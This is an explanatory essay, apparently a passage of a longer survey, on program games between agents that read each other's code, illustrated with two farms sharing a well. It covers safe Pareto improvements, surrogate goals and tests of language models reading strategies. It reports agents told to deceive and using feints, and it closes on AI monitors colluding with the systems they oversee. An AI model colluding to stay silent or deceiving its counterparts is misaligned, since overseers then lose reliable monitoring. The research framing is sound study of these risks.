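A program can also determine what the other will do by running it. The simplest version never finishes, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed solving this by having each program sometimes cooperate without running the other.

Suppose A's program cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time and otherwise runs B's program and copies the result. If B's program works the same way, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, and the chain stops after 19 nested simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice, so both farms always keep the bargain. If B's program always cheats instead, B averages 33.25 rather than the 80 it could have had, and A averages 29.5, only half a unit less than with no deal.

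Programs of these two kinds should also be able to cooperate with each other. If DupocBot had a proof that the simulating program would cooperate, DupocBot would cooperate, and the simulating program would copy it. Löb's theorem applies to this kind of loop.

| Program | What it must verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The two texts are identical | Harmless differences end cooperation |
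| Proof-based | A proof within the length limit that the other will cooperate with it | The search can take very long, and complicated code may have no short proof |
| Simulation-based | What the other does when it runs | It needs to run all of the other's code, and the other has to finish |

All three work only if the code they read is the code that will run, but none requires knowing what the other farm wants. They mainly overcome distrust of performance, and they make motives less important because even a hostile neighbour can't break the bargain through its program. They do much less about distrust of statements. If B has lied about how much water the well holds, A will still be short of water in August even if B's program carries out the bargain perfectly.

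### Programs that demand too much

Readable programs can support many agreements besides the trade at 80 each. According to a general result about commitment, players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium if each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. For the farms, this includes every feasible division that leaves each with 30 or more, so they may still disagree over which to choose.

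*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how this can happen even when both sides can read everything. In the farm example, suppose A thinks B has probably submitted a program that accepts 40 if A's program always demands 90, and otherwise demands 90. That would be sensible for B, because it takes advantage of a partner that yields and avoids a clash with one that doesn't. A's best reply is a program that always demands 90. If B expects A to have submitted the same kind of conditional program, B also submits one that always demands 90. The farms then still get 30 each, even though both programs read each other correctly.

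### Safe Pareto improvements

If the farms can't agree on how to divide the gains, they may still agree to make a clash less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study games that players delegate to representatives. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. The players can instead agree on new instructions that rule out some strategies and have the representatives value outcomes differently from the players. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if no player can end up worse off than under the default, so players can accept them without estimating how likely a clash was.

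The farms might try a simple version of this by agreeing in advance that if their demands clash, they will split the well and the tractor evenly and get 50 each instead of 30. As long as neither farm changes its demand, the agreement can't leave either worse off.

But the agreement gives them a reason to change their demands. Suppose each farm can demand only 40 or 90. Before the agreement, a farm that expected its neighbour to demand 90 did best by demanding 40. Now each farm gets 50 if both demand 90, so demanding 90 is better whatever the neighbour does, and both do it. If A would have demanded 90 and B 40 without the agreement, signing it reduces A's income by 40 and the farms' joint income from 130 to 100.

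The agreement works better if the farms can also demand 80. Neither then has any reason to demand 40, so a demand of 90 can no longer succeed, and 80 is the best one left. A farm confident of getting 90 would still refuse to sign.

### Keeping the demands unchanged

To avoid this problem, the farms can change every payoff, not only the worst one. The last column of the table multiplies each original payoff by 0.8 and adds 28, assuming that the farms can pay each other.

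| Demands (A, B) | Original payoffs | Even split after a clash | All payoffs rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 90, 40 | 90, 40 | 90, 40 | 100, 60 |
| 40, 90 | 40, 90 | 40, 90 | 60, 100 |
| 90, 90 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 | 52, 52 |

Every outcome in the last column is better for both farms than the original one. Rescaling doesn't change preferences, so a farm with the same expectations about its neighbour has the same best demand as before. For example, if both farms are guessing, each still demands 90 with probability 5/6, but they now average 60 instead of 40. To carry out the second row, they make the trade and B pays A 20.

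Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call this kind of arrangement a token game. The players commit to how they will act for each combination of choices, then write down their choices, which mean nothing in themselves. The argument assumes, as Oesterheld and Conitzer did, that players ignore any strategy that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and scale. The second assumption is reasonable for players who calculate carefully, but people might well become bolder when a clash would do them less harm, even if the other payoffs have changed in proportion.

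Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. The countries could also claim the whole seaway, including each other's waters. Neither would do this alone, because the outrage would help its rival. But if both do it and only one uses its navy, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7 instead of 5. By committing to lotteries that include such outcomes, the countries can replace 5 and 0 with 5 and 2, and raise the result of two announcements from 2 each to 3.2 each. Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2, so war should give each country −4. The paper gives −5.5, which is a small error, since a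 lottery that gives exactly −4 is available.

Such an improvement isn't always possible. If the farms can demand 80, their bargaining may already lead to a trade at 80 each, which can't be improved for both. A rescaling that keeps 80 at 80 and raises 30 would have to lower 90, so a farm that hoped for 90 could lose. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for ways around such limits. It finds that more games allow a safe improvement if players can commit to destroying some of their own gains, and that payments between players help much more in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token outcome, an improvement exists in almost every game whose payoffs don't always add up to the same total. The outsider, unlike the players, would need to estimate how the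 players will behave.

A third party can use the same reasoning when setting the rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game two others will play. This person can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting the result of either.

### Surrogate goals

A player may also be able to unilaterally reduce the harm from threats by giving its representative a surrogate goal, which is a concern for something the player itself hardly cares about. The surrogate goal is meant to draw threats away from what the player does care about.

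Suppose B's representative might threaten to wreck A's pump, a loss of 50 to A, unless A pays 20. A could tell its own representative to treat the burning of an empty shed as an equal loss. If B's representative then threatens the shed instead, and A's representative pays as often as it would have to save the pump, B does as well as before. But if A's representative refuses to pay and B's representative carries out the threat, A loses only the empty shed.

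A's representative must be as willing to pay to save the shed as to save the pump. If it is more willing, A invites more threats, and if it is less willing, B's representative will go back to threatening the pump. B also has to believe that A's representative will treat the shed as valuable, although everyone knows that A doesn't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that making this credible requires a clear view of how the representative decides. A readable program might offer this, but they consider it unattainable when someone with a stake in the result makes the decision in their own mind. They therefore prefer promises about visible actions, because an observer can check afterwards whether a player kept them.

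### The guarantee of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé

Several safe improvements are often possible, and one may favour A while another favours B. The players could then fail to agree on one, and the original problem would return. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a partial solution for players who submit programs. Their solution assumes that each player chooses the best program given its expectations, but not that those expectations are correct.

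Their programs renegotiate when their first choices clash. If A submits such a program, it works as follows.

1. It checks whether B's program also renegotiates. If not, it acts on its default, for example by demanding 90.
2. If B's program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both acted on their defaults.
3. If that result is wasteful, each program produces a list of outcomes that it would accept instead. Every outcome on the list must be at least as good for both farms as the default result. The list can depend on the other program.
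4. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both. Otherwise the default result stands.

A player's guaranteed payoff is the lowest it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one on the Pareto frontier. Suppose the farms can demand 40, 80 or 90. In the efficient outcomes, they get 90 and 40, 80 and 80, 40 and 90, or a lottery between these. Each farm is therefore guaranteed 40, compared with 30 after an ordinary clash.

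To secure this, A's program adds to its list the outcomes in which B gets exactly 40 and A gets 40 or more. B's program adds those in which A gets exactly 40 and B gets 40 or more. The lists now overlap at the outcome in which each gets 40. A loses nothing by adding these outcomes, because each gives A more than 30. None gives B more than 40, so B seems to gain no new reason to bargain harder.

The list has to depend on the other program because a fixed addition could cost A money. Suppose A's and B's lists already overlap at an outcome worth 60 to A and 35 to B. If A's program always added an outcome worth 40 to each, the rule might pick that outcome instead, and A would lose 20. Against this program, A should add only outcomes that give A at least 60 and B exactly 40.

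### What the theorem assumes

The result needs all of these conditions:

- Each player knows the payoffs of both.
- The players submit their programs at the same time, and each can be sure that the other's program is binding.
- Players can randomise, or can otherwise reach the outcomes that their programs add to the lists.
- Each player believes that a program that refuses to renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program just as it would treat that program's default.
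- Each player believes that if it adds the outcomes described above, the other's list will not change, except perhaps by including some of the same outcomes.
- If the overlap grows by outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the old pick, the rule's new pick is at least as good for everyone too.

Under these conditions, a player never expects to lose by making the addition. But it may not expect to gain either, so this doesn't prove that the player will make the addition. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent player chooses the longer list.

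The guarantee matters most when a clash would be disastrous. If the farms can make any demand from 30 to 92.5, the lowest efficient payoff is 30, which they would get without a deal, so the guarantee doesn't help them. But if a clash would start a feud that left each farm with 5, they would be guaranteed 30 instead. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of mutually assured destruction in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If each side would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the theorem rules out annihilation.

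### Why further renegotiation doesn't help

The farms now get 40 each when they could have had 80 each, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that they might not renegotiate again, however many rounds the programs allow.

Suppose A thinks B's program will probably accept 40 and let A have 90, unless it detects that A would settle for less. If A lists the trade that gives each farm 80, B can strike out the outcome that gives A 90 and get 80 instead of 40. A therefore leaves the trade off its list. B may believe the same about A, in which case both leave it off and get 40 each. Another round would give each farm the same choice and the same reason to hold out.

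The outcomes that secure the guarantee differ because they offer B no more than 40. Beyond that level, any outcome A adds to protect itself against one kind of neighbour may cost it money with another. To do better, the farms would need different beliefs about each other, or a standard of fairness that both accept.

### A gap in the argument

Lukas Finnveden has since pointed out that B might have a reason to shorten its list after all, and one of the theorem's authors has accepted that this makes the argument questionable. B reads A's program before its own program produces a list. If A's program adds the safe outcomes whatever B does, B can risk bargaining harder with A than it would with a program without this protection. The even split after a clash similarly made high demands less risky.

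The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but it is now unclear whether rational players would believe that nobody will respond to the addition by bargaining harder. One proposed repair is to have A's program add the outcomes only if B's program doesn't shorten its list in response, so that B can't gain by shortening it. The author who suggested this thought it promising but was not very confident that it would work. Until someone proves a corrected version, the guarantee is plausible but not established.

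### Ultimatums and first moves

If B can read A's program, A can use it to prove that it will cooperate, but also to prove that it will never back down, a risk Dafoe and colleagues warned about in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. A program that always demands 90 puts the same pressure on B as A's contract to supply a crop that needs the whole well, and B can see from the code that A isn't bluffing.

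Macé and colleagues accept that transparency could make aggressive commitments more attractive, but argue that it also lets agents verify cooperative ones. B could submit a program that never accepts less than 80, whatever the other program does. If A can read this program before choosing, A does best by demanding 80. So transparency favours whoever commits first, who isn't necessarily the aggressor.

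As with the crop contracts, both farms might therefore commit to 90 before either has read the other's program. Renegotiation would make the outcome less harmful if both programs allowed it. But the theorem covers only simultaneous choices, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open the case where one player moves first. They note that the first player's decision to renegotiate might reveal some of its private information. If that decision suggested that the first player feared a clash, for example, the second might demand more.

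Macé and colleagues also assume that each player treats its own choice as almost no evidence about the other's, or ignores such evidence. This assumption fits two strangers better than two copies of the same AI system, because a copy that decides to be stubborn has good reason to expect the other to do the same. That expectation might make both copies more careful, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

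### Checking code written by language models

The programs in these proofs are short and precise, whereas a neural network makes its decisions through a very large number of weights. B can't tell from the weights what the network will do in July, and a proof about its behaviour may be far too hard to find. One response is to let the network write a short program and commit to following it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They also removed the comments and disguised the names in the code so that labels couldn't reveal the answer.

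| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models followed the logic of the code. They made more mistakes with programs that involve chance. Newer models may well do better.

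An accuracy of 88 per cent could make the trade worthwhile for farm A. If half of all programs cooperate and the model's mistakes are equally common in both directions, 88 per cent of the programs it approves will keep the bargain. The trade is then worth 0.88 × 80 + 0.12 × 20 = 72.8 to A, compared with 50 from a secure even split. But the programs in this test came from a library and weren't written to fool a reader. B could write its program to resemble the 12 per cent that the model misjudges.

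Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents, all using the model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents wrote programs over ten rounds, and before each new round they could read the program their opponent had used in the previous one. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which Stastny and colleagues also used.

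The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. This may be partly because the agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model playing itself, and a deceiver that is a better programmer than its victim might do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier study in which agents that could inspect each other and learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation.

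Agents may also have partial information about each other. A might be able to send B's system test questions without seeing how it works, or know only that the same company built both systems. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces, instead of showing it that program. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread. This suggests that imperfect inspection can still help, although the experiments used a fixed set of simple programs rather than neural networks.

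### Showing one program and running another

B could show A an honest program in April and run a different one in July. A could not detect the switch by reading the April code more carefully. One safeguard is to have both programs run on a system that neither farm controls. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention blockchain contracts, which are stored in a shared record that many computers maintain and could carry out a transaction depending on the terms of other contracts. They also suggest that countries could write climate laws that bind them only if other countries pass laws with suitable terms. A legislature can't secretly replace a published law, but it can repeal the law or fail to enforce it.

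Sauerberg and Oesterheld's checkable promises offer weaker protection. A can see in July whether B took the water, whatever program B was running. But A then needs a court or the threat of a bad reputation to punish B, so part of the enforcement problem returns. Even if B runs exactly the program it showed A, that program controls only the equipment connected to it. If B owns a second pump with a manual switch, B can use it to drain the well while the program runs as agreed.

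### Cooperation against outsiders

Two parties that can verify each other's promises can also cooperate in ways that harm others. The farms' programs could agree to drain a stream that a third farm depends on, and each could verify that the other would not back out.

Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about this danger in AI systems. Some safety methods have one AI system criticise or monitor another, and they fail if the two collude. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. The experiments in which more information led to more cooperation may therefore give people who rely on such monitoring a reason to limit, rather than increase, what the systems can learn about each other.
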